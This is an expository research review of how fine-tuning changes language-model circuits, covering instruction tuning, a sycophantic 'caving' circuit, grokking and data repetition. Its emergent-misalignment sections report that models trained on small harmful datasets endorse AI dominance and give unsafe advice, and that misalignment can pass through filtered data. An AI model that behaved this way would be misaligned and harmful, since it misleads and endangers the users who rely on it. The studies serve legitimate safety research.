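*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt states something false, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and ends with an unfinished sentence about the same fact for the model to complete. Some attention heads (context heads) push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and others (memory heads) push it towards the answer it learned in pretraining.

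The tuned models followed the false statement far less often, and this large change in behavior needs an explanation. The table gives the results on 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. The numbers of shared heads and edges are calculated from the published similarities.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the false statement, base | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
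| Followed the false statement, tuned | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Top 10 heads in common | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Top 50 edges in common | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Drop after disabling 5 context heads, base | 31 points | 41 points | 83 points |
| Drop after disabling 5 context heads, tuned | 10 points | 12 points | 34 points |

The tuned models rarely followed the prompt to begin with, so their drops are small in absolute terms. Relative to the starting rate, disabling the context heads reduced prompt-following by 46% in the base Llama and 38% in the tuned one, and by 95% and 92% in the corresponding Gemma models. Disabling random sets of five heads in the same layers changed the rate by at most 3 points on average. Only two or three heads per model family switched between favoring the prompt and favoring memory.

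Pandere and colleagues call this gating, meaning that tuning changes the strength of the same heads. The evidence about heads is strong, but the evidence about edges is mixed. In Qwen, 22 of the top 50 edges dropped out, much as Wang, Hu and colleagues found with arithmetic, where nodes also changed less than edges. Edge overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 edges in all three families, but between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance that head overlap would settle whether a circuit counted as rewired and that edge overlap could only refine the label, so no change in the edges could have led them to conclude that tuning had rewired the circuit. Running the base model's circuit alone in the tuned model would have been a more direct test, but they didn't do this.

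They suggest that tools calibrated on a base model, such as methods that steer its behavior by adjusting particular heads, should work on the deployed version. But they gave both models plain text without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Users almost always reach deployed models through such a template. A separate study of misleading hints in prompts shows how much the input format can change a comparison between base and tuned models.

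### Two hundred examples

If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model that had the right answer often switches to B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* calls this caving and traces it through several families of models. The researchers ran each question with and without the hint. In the run with the hint, they replaced one head's output at the final token with its output from the run without it, and they ranked heads by how many switches this reversed. In three of the models, replacing the outputs of the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of switches, measured on examples mostly not used for the ranking, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

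Comparing base and tuned models with a chat template was misleading. Four of the six base models answered few questions correctly in that format, so they had few right answers to abandon, and tuning seemed to increase caving in four models. In plain text, that increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. The base models often caved in plain text, and tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six.

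The same study contains the only direct evidence on circuits after very small tuning runs. The researchers used LoRA to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints, for two epochs in batches of 8, or 50 updates. They compared the result with Tulu-3, which other developers had tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples. With the chat template, the 200-example models gave the hinted wrong answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, and Tulu-3 did so on 80% at the end of its supervised stage. The base model did so on about a fifth.

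The eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54%, 69% and 73% of the switches in the three models trained on different samples of 200 examples. Random sets of heads reversed at most 3%. Training on 200 code examples also produced caving at around Tulu-3's level, but the same heads reversed only 37% to 58% of the switches.

This looks like the activation of an existing circuit, and two results without any fine-tuning support that reading. When the researchers placed eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question, the base model's caving rose from 22% to 69%. Resetting six heads of the known circuit reversed 53% of the switches this caused. The researchers also added a single vector, the average difference between Tulu-3's and the base model's activations, to one layer of the base model. The base model then caved on 87% of questions,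 compared with 78% for Tulu-3 and 18% with a random vector.

Copying weights between the models suggests that the larger tuning run changed the information reaching the circuit's main heads much more than the heads themselves. Putting the base model's query and output weights for these heads into Tulu-3 left its caving at 81% to 82%. The main heads sit in layers 15 to 20, but copying Tulu-3's first twelve layers into the base model raised its caving from 21% to 90%, and copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57%. Changes to the heads' inputs may explain how a circuit can stay the same while behavior changes a lot.

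The later stages of training show amplification more directly. In Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, reinforcement learning strengthened the hint's effect in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, where the relative weight change was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion version. In the smaller models, swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's behavior on hints that suggest an answer.

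The 200-example result has gaps. The eight heads left 27% to 46% of the switches unexplained in the models tuned on ordinary examples, and the researchers didn't search those models for new heads. The pool of test questions also included some that they had used to pick the heads. The models from the small runs were worse, answering about half of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for Tulu-3. The circuit also matters less outside multiple choice. When Llama answered open questions, resetting the known heads reversed only 7% of switches, barely more than resetting random heads did.

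### Four thousand bad examples

A small dataset can also change a model's behavior on topics far from the training examples. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then found the effect across model families and sizes, and after training on bad medical, financial or risk-taking advice.

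Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how far the effects of training on harmful answers spread. They wrote harmful answers for twelve kinds of prompt, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each kind, they trained a separate copy of a model with LoRA on 4,100 examples for one epoch. With 16 examples per batch, each run had about 256 updates and took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

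They then tested every copy on all twelve kinds of prompt. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly unsafe or untruthful. On average, 52% of the answers from the Llama-3.1-8B copies were misaligned, although each copy had trained on only one of the twelve kinds. In a smaller comparison, 6.7% of the original model's answers were misaligned before this training.

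Misalignment depended much more on the training task than on the subject. Copies of OLMo-3-7B trained on bad tutoring gave misaligned answers 63% of the time, and copies trained on bad summaries 24%. Averages by subject were almost the same, at 46% for medicine, 46% for sports and 48% for finance. These figures are more consistent with a change in how the model tutors or gives advice than with the model learning wrong medical facts, which should have done the most damage on medical questions.

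Askin and colleagues also trained models on answers written by another, misaligned model. The trained models became misaligned even though the visibly harmful answers had been removed, an effect known as subliminal learning. The content of the data mattered more than the amount, so keeping the fine-tuning set small would not have been a reliable precaution. About 1,200 answers to varied everyday prompts, repeated for three epochs, produced a misalignment rate of 58% in Llama. Training on 7,500 answers to mathematics problems per epoch, also for three epochs, produced a rate of 26%.

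### A new mechanism or an old one

A model trained on bad medical tutoring also gives bad financial advice. It can't have learned this from its medical examples, so it must already have been able to write such advice, and the training presumably made it more likely to do so. Askin and colleagues cite several studies consistent with this. They find that a few directions in a model's activations, which resemble character traits, predict the behavior and can produce it. Training on unrelated subjects yields very similar directions, and a direction fitted to a single example can be enough to produce the behavior. Another study they cite attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. In that case, fine-tuning would have removed a wrapper, and the harmful behavior would again be an ability the model already had.

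Askin and colleagues retrained the misaligned models on good answers, using as much data as had made them misaligned. Misalignment usually fell almost to zero, even when the good answers covered a different subject and task. Neither this experiment nor Chhabra and colleagues' retraining of corrupted name-picking models included a control that had never learned the good behavior, so neither proves that the original mechanism survived.

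Their experiment with artificial tasks shows how quickly such a switch can happen. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model on tasks that each had two acceptable answers, then trained it to give only the first kind. Ten more updates on the second kind, in batches of 16, raised the model's use of the second answer by 84 to 93 points on that task. The rise was about as large in four subjects that those updates didn't cover, including one unrelated to the training subject.

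Here the model certainly had the second answer before fine-tuning, because the researchers had put it in the pretraining data. For an easy task, that answer's share of the data made little difference to how far the change from fine-tuning spread to other cases. For a hard task, raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from 7% to 15%. Pretraining data can therefore affect how widely the changes from a short fine-tuning run spread, at least on hard tasks.

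A single direction also accounted for much of the change that the ten updates made in the artificial setting, but not all of it. Adding the direction to the aligned model's activations reduced its use of the first answer from 96% to 23%, while subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations only raised that figure from 55% to 64%. Askin and colleagues suggest that training had moved the model into a state that is easier to enter than to leave.

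An abrupt change in behavior wouldn't by itself show that a circuit had been replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer's logit starts 4 below the safe answer's and that each update raises it by 0.5 relative to the safe answer's. If these are the only two answers, the chance of the harmful one is 2% at the start, 12% after four updates, 50% after eight and 88% after twelve. Most of the change in probability happens between the fourth and twelfth updates, though the logits move at the same speed throughout. Askin and colleagues cite a report that subliminal learning sets in sharply once the number of examples passes a threshold, and a steady change in logits could explain a threshold like that too.

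The evidence favors the view that fine-tuning makes the model use an old ability more strongly rather than creating a new mechanism. But the evidence covers only behavior and directions, and a direction describes what a layer represents without identifying the heads or MLPs that write it there. To show that the components are the same, researchers would need to find the components that produce a bad answer in the original model, for example by using a prompt that elicits such an answer, and then disable them in the fine-tuned model.

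### One model, one task, several dataset sizes

*Many Biases, One Circuit* comes closest to settling whether small datasets leave circuits intact. It trained the Llama base model on 20, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 examples and measured caving each time, but reset heads only in the models trained on 200. Every run also lasted two epochs, so the smallest had about 5 updates and the largest had 1,250, and any difference between them could come from the number of examples or the length of training.

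Fixing every run at 1,250 updates would remove that problem. With batches of 8, each run would make 2 passes over 5,000 examples, 50 over 200, or 500 over 20. At each size, the researchers would search for the circuit again, run the base model's circuit alone in the tuned model, and then disable it. They would need several random samples for every size, since the share of switches that the eight heads reversed ranged from 54% to 73% across three samples of 200. They would also need to repeat the search on an unchanged model as a baseline.

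To test whether fine-tuning preserves a circuit, the base model must already be able to do the task in the test's format. Given a chat template, the Llama base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly without a hint, so there was little for fine-tuning to preserve. In plain text it answered 48% correctly, which is enough to test whether the old circuit still works. If training on small datasets doesn't damage the circuit, the circuit should do about as well on its own after 500 passes over 20 examples as after 2 passes over 5,000. If repetition makes the model memorize, as it did in the addition networks that lost their general circuit, the old circuit should fail first on the smallest datasets, while the training loss stays low.

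## Whether pretrained models generalize late when fine-tuned

A model that passes over a small dataset hundreds of times may simply memorize it. In the small networks that learned modular arithmetic, memorizing came first and a general method took over much later. Several recent papers report that language models also keep improving on new questions after they have fitted their training data, and some call this grokking. The papers use the word for very different observations. A true case of late generalization in a fine-tuned model would need four things:

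- The model's fit to the training set stops improving.
- Its performance on held-out examples (examples of the same task that it didn't train on) stays flat for a long stretch afterwards.
- Held-out performance then rises, with no change in the data or the settings.
- The circuit changes along with the rise, and an intervention on the network shows this.

The first three can seem to be present when only accuracy is measured. In an invented example, a model learns a set of facts, and each epoch raises the right answer's logit by 1 relative to the only wrong answer. The gap starts at −5 for the wording in the training set and at −15 for a rephrased question, so the model gets the training questions right after epoch 5 and the rephrased ones after epoch 15. Held-out accuracy would stay at zero for ten epochs after training accuracy reached 100% and then jump, even though one mechanism had been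 strengthening steadily. The loss on the rephrased questions would show this steady change, falling by about 1 per epoch from the start.

The circuit condition is needed because accuracy and mechanism can come apart, as they did in the fake grokking that He and colleagues found.

### Fifty news questions, thirty times over

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. They trained the models on 50 questions about news from September 2024 and on 150 questions about 25 invented people, with one example per update. They tested the models after 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs, so the longest runs had 1,500 updates on the news and 4,500 on the people. The table gives each OpenAI model's best score at any of these points.

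| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, rephrased | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, date moved to the future | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people, original question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, rephrased | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Comparing two people, before training | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| Comparing two people, after training | 30% | 29% | 39% |

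Wu and colleagues saw strong memorization by epoch 10, while performance on the modified questions kept improving up to epoch 30. They infer that the models were learning something beyond memorization. But they describe a slower improvement with no flat stretch before it, and four test points are too few to show whether any of it was sudden. The gain also came mainly on rephrased questions with the same answers, where a stronger association between question and answer is enough. The models got no better at comparing two people, and they declined at most 10% of the questions about future dates, all of which they should have declined.

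One of the other datasets came closer to the pattern that precedes grokking. Wu and colleagues invented new names for functions in a popular programming library and trained on 50 questions about them for up to 20 epochs. The OpenAI models memorized 94% to 100% of the answers but used the new names correctly in code only 6% to 18% of the time. A grokking network spends most of its training like this, having memorized its training data without generalizing. But these runs ended after 1,000 updates, whereas the division network that Power and colleagues trained showed almost no sign of generalizing before update 100,000. The Gemini models barely memorized the news or the invented people, so their results can't show whether generalization would follow memorization. Nobody outside the companies could look for a change in the circuits, because the companies keep the weights private.

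### One mathematics problem, repeated

The best-known report of gains after saturation comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and the update makes the better-than-average answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single algebra problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems.

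The model's accuracy on the sail problem reached its ceiling before step 100. Between steps 100 and 1,540, its average score on six sets of mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points. With a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Each step consisted of eight gradient updates, so the second run lasted 16,000 updates. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this continued improvement "post-saturation generalization".

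However, held-out performance improved before saturation. In runs on two other problems, the score on the 500 tests reached its peak of 64.0% at step 20 in one and 65.6% at step 80 in the other, so much of the gain came almost at once. The researchers think that for some training problems the gain came mainly from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, though training on the sail problem clearly improved the score further.

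They instead distinguish their result from grokking by the small effect of weight decay. The model scored 71.8% with only the reward-driven part of the loss and 71.4% with weight decay added. Since weight decay strongly affects grokking, they conclude that a different process produced their result. But networks can grok without weight decay, as the division network did, which weakens this argument. The missing flat stretch is a better reason to distinguish the result from grokking.

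The late gains depended on an extra term in the loss that encourages varied output. Without it, performance improved little after step 150. This makes sense because once every sampled answer is right, none is better than average, so the reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from. The extra term keeps the model trying new solutions. With 1,024 sampled answers per step, the model had written about 1.4 million solutions to the sail problem by step 1,400. Around then it began to mix the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. So although the dataset held one problem, the model trained on a large and changing set of texts, unlike in supervised fine-tuning that repeats the same few examples.

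Several results suggest that the training drew out an ability the model already had. Before this training, the model usually got every step of the sail problem right except the final cube root. Training with the variety term alone, without any reward, raised the score on the 500 problems to 63.4%. Rewarding the model only for the absurd answer 929,725 still led to a score of 64.4%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, which is hard to explain unless the model could already reason in those subjects to some degree.

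One behavior did change late. After about step 1,250, the model's test answers more often contained the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". The model sometimes checked its work before fine-tuning too, so this may be an existing behavior growing stronger. Researchers could test that by comparing the circuits that produce the checking before and after step 1,250.

### Long runs with no late rise

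The longer supervised runs are evidence against late generalization. In the 100-epoch run by Mousavi and colleagues, recall peaked early and then fell. In their ten-epoch run, they took the circuit from epoch 7, when the model recalled the most facts, and ran it in the models from other epochs. The circuit did best at epoch 7 and then got worse. The concept circuits that Yao and colleagues followed settled about halfway through a ten-epoch run, with no later jump.

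Reinforcement learning on 1,209 problems didn't produce a late rise in test scores either. After 2,000 steps, the model still hadn't fully fitted those problems, and its test scores had not improved significantly since step 1,000.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because in several of the runs there was little for the model to learn late in training. A birth date or a president's name can't be inferred from other birth dates or presidents, but in modular addition one rule covers every unseen case, and a network that learns it goes from chance to perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small, which was fine-tuned for 100 epochs on name-picking, had already learned the rule before fine-tuning began. A fair test needs a rule that the pretrained model doesn't know and a training set large enough to teach it.

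### What circuit stability measures

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes that grokking, or late generalization, occurs precisely when the stability of a model's circuits increases, and forgetting when it decreases. It reports supporting evidence from the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B on factual recall, logical and commonsense reasoning, and tests of bias. If the proposal is right, developers could detect generalization from the training set alone.

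Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives the definition. Sun starts from a soft circuit, which assigns every edge in the model a number instead of marking it as in or out:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ disabled, $L$ is a performance measure, and the average runs over the task's inputs $x$ and answers $y$. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and computes a soft circuit for each. A model is stable if

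$$\inf_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is a way of dividing up the task, $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn at random from it, and $K$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two circuits rank the edges. The infimum picks out the division on which the model does worst. If a task has two equally common subtasks whose rankings correlate at 0.6, its stability is 0.8, because half of the draws compare a subtask with itself.

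Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than 79,000 edges. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which made 64 subtasks. When Sun linked subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more, the subtasks formed about five families, such as sums with equally long numbers and sums where the first number is longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 formed one family. The model's accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers. Swapping a long number and a short one, for example, sometimes changed it by more than 20%. Order shouldn't matter in addition, so the separate circuits plausibly reflect a real weakness.

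Stability compares subtasks within one model at one moment, so it doesn't directly measure whether fine-tuning has reorganized the model's circuits. Fine-tuning could replace a circuit entirely and leave stability unchanged if the new circuit served the subtasks as evenly as the old one. Stability could also rise without any replacement. In the fact-combining networks that He and colleagues studied, long training brought isolated facts into a route that the network already used for other facts, which should make the soft circuits for the two kinds of fact more alike. A rise in stability at the moment of generalization would therefore be consistent with either strengthening or replacing a circuit.

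The workshop paper also describes grokking as the point at which "memorization abruptly ends during training". This description doesn't require held-out performance to plateau, so stability and generalization could match in a run where both simply improved.

### Delays during pretraining

Language models might still generalize late while they learn from scratch. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for this in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many sub-networks (the experts), and each input passes through only some of them.

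Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had fallen below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization on benchmark questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects, after fine-tuning each checkpoint with LoRA to follow instructions. They grouped the training texts by when the model memorized them and the benchmark questions by when it began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. In all four mathematics pairs they show, benchmark accuracy jumped well after the training loss had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later.

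Part of this pattern follows from the sorting. If a group contains only questions that the model answers consistently from a given checkpoint on, accuracy on that group will jump around that checkpoint whatever the cause. Li and colleagues concentrated on the texts the model memorized early, which left the most time for a later jump. The model also saw most texts only about once, so a low loss may mean it had learned from similar texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

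They also found that after the loss on a set of texts had leveled off, the routes those texts took through the experts kept changing. Different texts came to follow more similar routes, and each route became more consistent from layer to layer. The addition network similarly built its rotation circuit while its training loss was flat. The changes in the routes correlated with benchmark scores, and a theorem about a one-layer model supports the link, but this doesn't show that the scores depended on the new routes.

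Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the LoRA step makes it unclear whether the changes came from pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out split. Muckatira and colleagues built one for grammar. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps on pairs of sentences like "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase that carries the contrast (here "Paula references" or "Paula reference") appeared word for word in the training text, and as held out otherwise.

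On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models usually reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on held-out pairs. A sixth pattern, a second form of agreement between determiner and noun, showed no lag in any of three runs. Muckatira and colleagues tested whether group size alone could explain the lag by randomly reassigning the pairs 1,000 times, and the random groups didn't reproduce it.

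These controls don't rule out an effect of word frequency. A phrase that appears word for word in the training text probably contains common words, and a model may learn to use common words correctly before rare ones. The split also counts a phrase as exposed if it appears at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if the model was already getting the pair right. The lag is the gap between when the two groups reach 80%, so the exposed group may not have saturated and the held-out group may not have stayed flat.

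Attention from the word that carries the contrast to the earlier word that determines its form grew mainly in a few heads, which differed between grammatical patterns. Muckatira and colleagues call this a reorganization of attention, but they didn't disable those heads to see whether the new accuracy depended on them.

| Study | Starting point | Training fit saturates | Held-out performance stays flat | Later rise | Circuit change |
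|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pretrained | Yes, in accuracy | No | Gradual | Weights not public |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Pretrained | Yes, in accuracy | No | Gradual, 3 to 10 points | Untested |
| Mousavi and colleagues, 100 epochs | Pretrained | Loss flattens | No, it falls | No | Untested |
| Li and colleagues | Random weights | Yes, in loss | Yes, partly because of the sorting | Yes, partly because of the sorting | Routes change, correlation only |
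| Muckatira and colleagues | Random weights | Not required | Not required | 100 to 900 steps later | Attention changes, no intervention |

### What a pretrained start does to the delay

Pretraining might make late generalization rare by giving the model useful features before fine-tuning begins. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting features matter by training a simple network to add modulo 113 with the numbers represented in four ways. With arbitrary symbols, the network fitted its training pairs long before it generalized. With binary digits, it generalized gradually from the start. With sines and cosines, which the rotation method uses, it generalized as soon as it fitted the training data.

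Their fourth representation came from one of OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors that reflect its meaning. These vectors carry general information about numbers, but generalization was still delayed, evidently because they lacked the structure that addition modulo 113 needs. This is some evidence that a pretrained model could generalize late on an unfamiliar task, though only the number representations were pretrained and the rest of the network started from random weights.

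The result also complicates the idea that lazy training causes the delay. Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuning the size of the initial weights didn't remove the delay. The empirical neural tangent kernel, a standard measure of how much the features change, moved similarly with all four representations, although only two produced a sharp delay.

Their remedy, GrokTransfer, trains a small network on the same task until it partly generalizes, then uses its representation of the inputs to initialize a larger network. In one test, each input had 80,000 numbers, two of which determined the answer, and the training set had 400 examples. An ordinary network fitted the training set by epoch 5 and began to generalize around epoch 80. A network with three neurons can't get more than 75% of examples right, because the rule has four cases and needs a neuron for each. But its weights picked out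 the two numbers that mattered, and Xu and colleagues prove that a large network starting from those weights generalizes without delay.

Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their model, the answer depends on a single direction $\omega_\star$ in the input, and the pretrained weights already contain part of it. The fine-tuned network computes

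$$f(x) = \sigma\big((\mu\,\omega_\star + u\,\omega)\cdot x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the direction pretraining supplied. Training adjusts the strength $u$ and direction $\omega$ of a LoRA correction, which starts with almost no strength and points in a random direction. The correction first has to find the right direction, and Nwemadji and colleagues calculate how long this search phase lasts.

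In the simplest case, where $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, the force that turns the correction towards $\omega_\star$ is proportional to $1 - \mu$, because a better pretrained model has less error left to guide the correction. Their formula makes the search about 20 times as long at $\mu = 0.9$ as at $\mu = 0.5$. The disadvantage is smaller than this suggests, because the average squared error before fine-tuning is $(1-\mu)^2$. The model with $\mu = 0.9$ therefore starts at an error of 0.01, which the model with $\mu = 0.5$ has to train to reach from 0.25. For some other choices of $\sigma$, the search never ends at certain values of $\mu$, but training on the squares of the answers for a while fixes this.

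The theories of Xu and colleagues and of Nwemadji and colleagues describe different delays. In GrokTransfer, the network fits its training set first and generalizes later. In the LoRA model, every example is new, so the network can't memorize anything. Its loss on the training stream tracks its loss on unseen data, and both fall when the search phase ends. Someone who watched only held-out accuracy in a LoRA run might mistake this delay for grokking, but the training loss would show that the model hadn't yet fitted the data.

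Nwemadji and colleagues also tested small image models. They pretrained one on handwritten letters and fine-tuned it with LoRA to recognize clothing. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, a version from early in pretraining (checkpoint 5) scored 80.2% and a later version (checkpoint 100) scored 77.5%, although the later one was better at letters. Each gained only 0.6 points between epochs 20 and 100 of fine-tuning, so the later version didn't catch up. In a second test, they pretrained on photographs of objects and fine-tuned on house numbers. Scores rose 11 to 13 points over the same period, but the later checkpoints still stayed behind.

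### A test with modular addition

The missing experiment would fine-tune a pretrained model on a task that makes networks grok when they start from random weights. Modular addition suits this well, because the rule covers every unseen pair and chance accuracy is below 1%. Researchers could train GPT-2 small on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, about 3,830 examples, from three starting points:

- random weights, as a control
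- the pretrained weights, with the numbers written in ordinary digits
- the pretrained weights, with an unfamiliar symbol standing for each number

If the control doesn't generalize late, the settings are wrong and the other two runs are weak evidence. The symbols keep the model from using its pretrained knowledge of numbers but leave the rest of its pretraining in place.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 1, the runs would need about 140,000 updates, or some 4,700 epochs in batches of 128, to apply as much total decay as the addition network had received when it finished its cleanup. Each run also needs a matching run without weight decay, because a late rise that appeared only with strong decay would be weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

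The researchers should record the loss on training pairs and on unseen pairs throughout, and decide beforehand what counts as late generalization. For instance, they could call it late if the held-out loss stays flat for ten times as many updates as the model took to fit its training set. They need several runs per starting point, because the timing of grokking varies a lot between runs.

Once the model fits the training pairs, researchers would extract the circuit that produces its correct answers on them. After any late rise in test accuracy, they would run that circuit alone in the later model, then disable it. If the circuit fails alone and the model does well without it, long fine-tuning has replaced a circuit in a pretrained model, which no study has yet shown. If the version with digits generalizes at once and the version with symbols generalizes late, the timing depends on how well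 the pretrained features suit the task. If only the random-weights control generalizes late, and both pretrained versions memorize the pairs without ever generalizing, the analogy with grokking fails on the task where it was most likely to hold.

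## Whether many passes over few examples match more unique examples

Good training examples are expensive, so developers want to know whether they can train a model repeatedly on the same few examples instead of collecting more. The answer also matters for circuits, because the addition networks lost their general circuit after long training on a small dataset.

A fair comparison has to hold the number of updates fixed, because otherwise any difference between two runs could come from the length of training alone. At a batch size of one, the number of updates is the number of epochs times the number of unique examples. A developer can therefore reach 51,200 updates with 1 epoch of 51,200 examples, 2 epochs of 25,600, 4 epochs of 12,800, and so on up to 128 epochs of 400. All eight runs process about the same amount of text and can follow the same learning-rate schedule, so they differ only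 in how often the text repeats.

### One budget spent eight ways

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on long reasoning traces, the worked solutions that a stronger model writes before its final answer. They started from pretrained Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B models that had no instruction tuning. The traces came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation.

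The researchers dropped traces longer than 10,000 tokens and drew random sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained on every set for 1 to 256 epochs with a batch size of one and no weight decay, leaving out combinations that needed more than 51,200 updates. Each combination of set size and epoch count was a separate run from the pretrained weights with its own learning-rate schedule.

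They tried several learning rates for each model on the single pass over 51,200 examples and kept the one that scored best, which was 0.00002 for the two larger models and 0.00003 for Qwen3-4B. This favored the single pass, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain what they found.

The table gives accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training answers that match the model's top guess.

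| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Its token accuracy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Its token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 78.8% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
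| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 100% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

The single pass did worst in all three models. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Even after 128 epochs on 400 examples, it scored 12 to 26 points higher than after the single pass, depending on the test. Kopiczko and colleagues list only one random seed, and one AIME problem is worth more than three points on that test, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the gaps between one epoch and eight are far too large to be noise.

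In a further experiment, adding unique examples still helped when the model made many passes over the data, but only when the examples were good. The researchers trained Olmo3-7B for sixteen epochs on mathematics solutions that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had written. Average accuracy was 26.1% with 400 solutions and 35.5% with 1,600. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, accuracy was 20.6% with 400 and 20.8% with 1,600. The larger sets also came with four times as many updates, so the extra examples may not explain the whole gain.

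### When to stop repeating

Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs. Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model's top guess gets right, which they measure on a fixed sample of 200 training examples. In their runs, test scores stopped improving at about the point where the models had memorized the training answers.

Memorization depended mostly on the number of epochs. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B had nearly memorized its training set whether the set held 200 examples or 3,200, although training on the larger set took sixteen times as many updates. By contrast, when Ou and colleagues followed circuits in GPT-2 and other models, the number of updates described the turning point better than the number of epochs. Both findings can be true, because a model has to see a particular text repeatedly to memorize it, while circuits may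 settle after a certain amount of training on any similar text.

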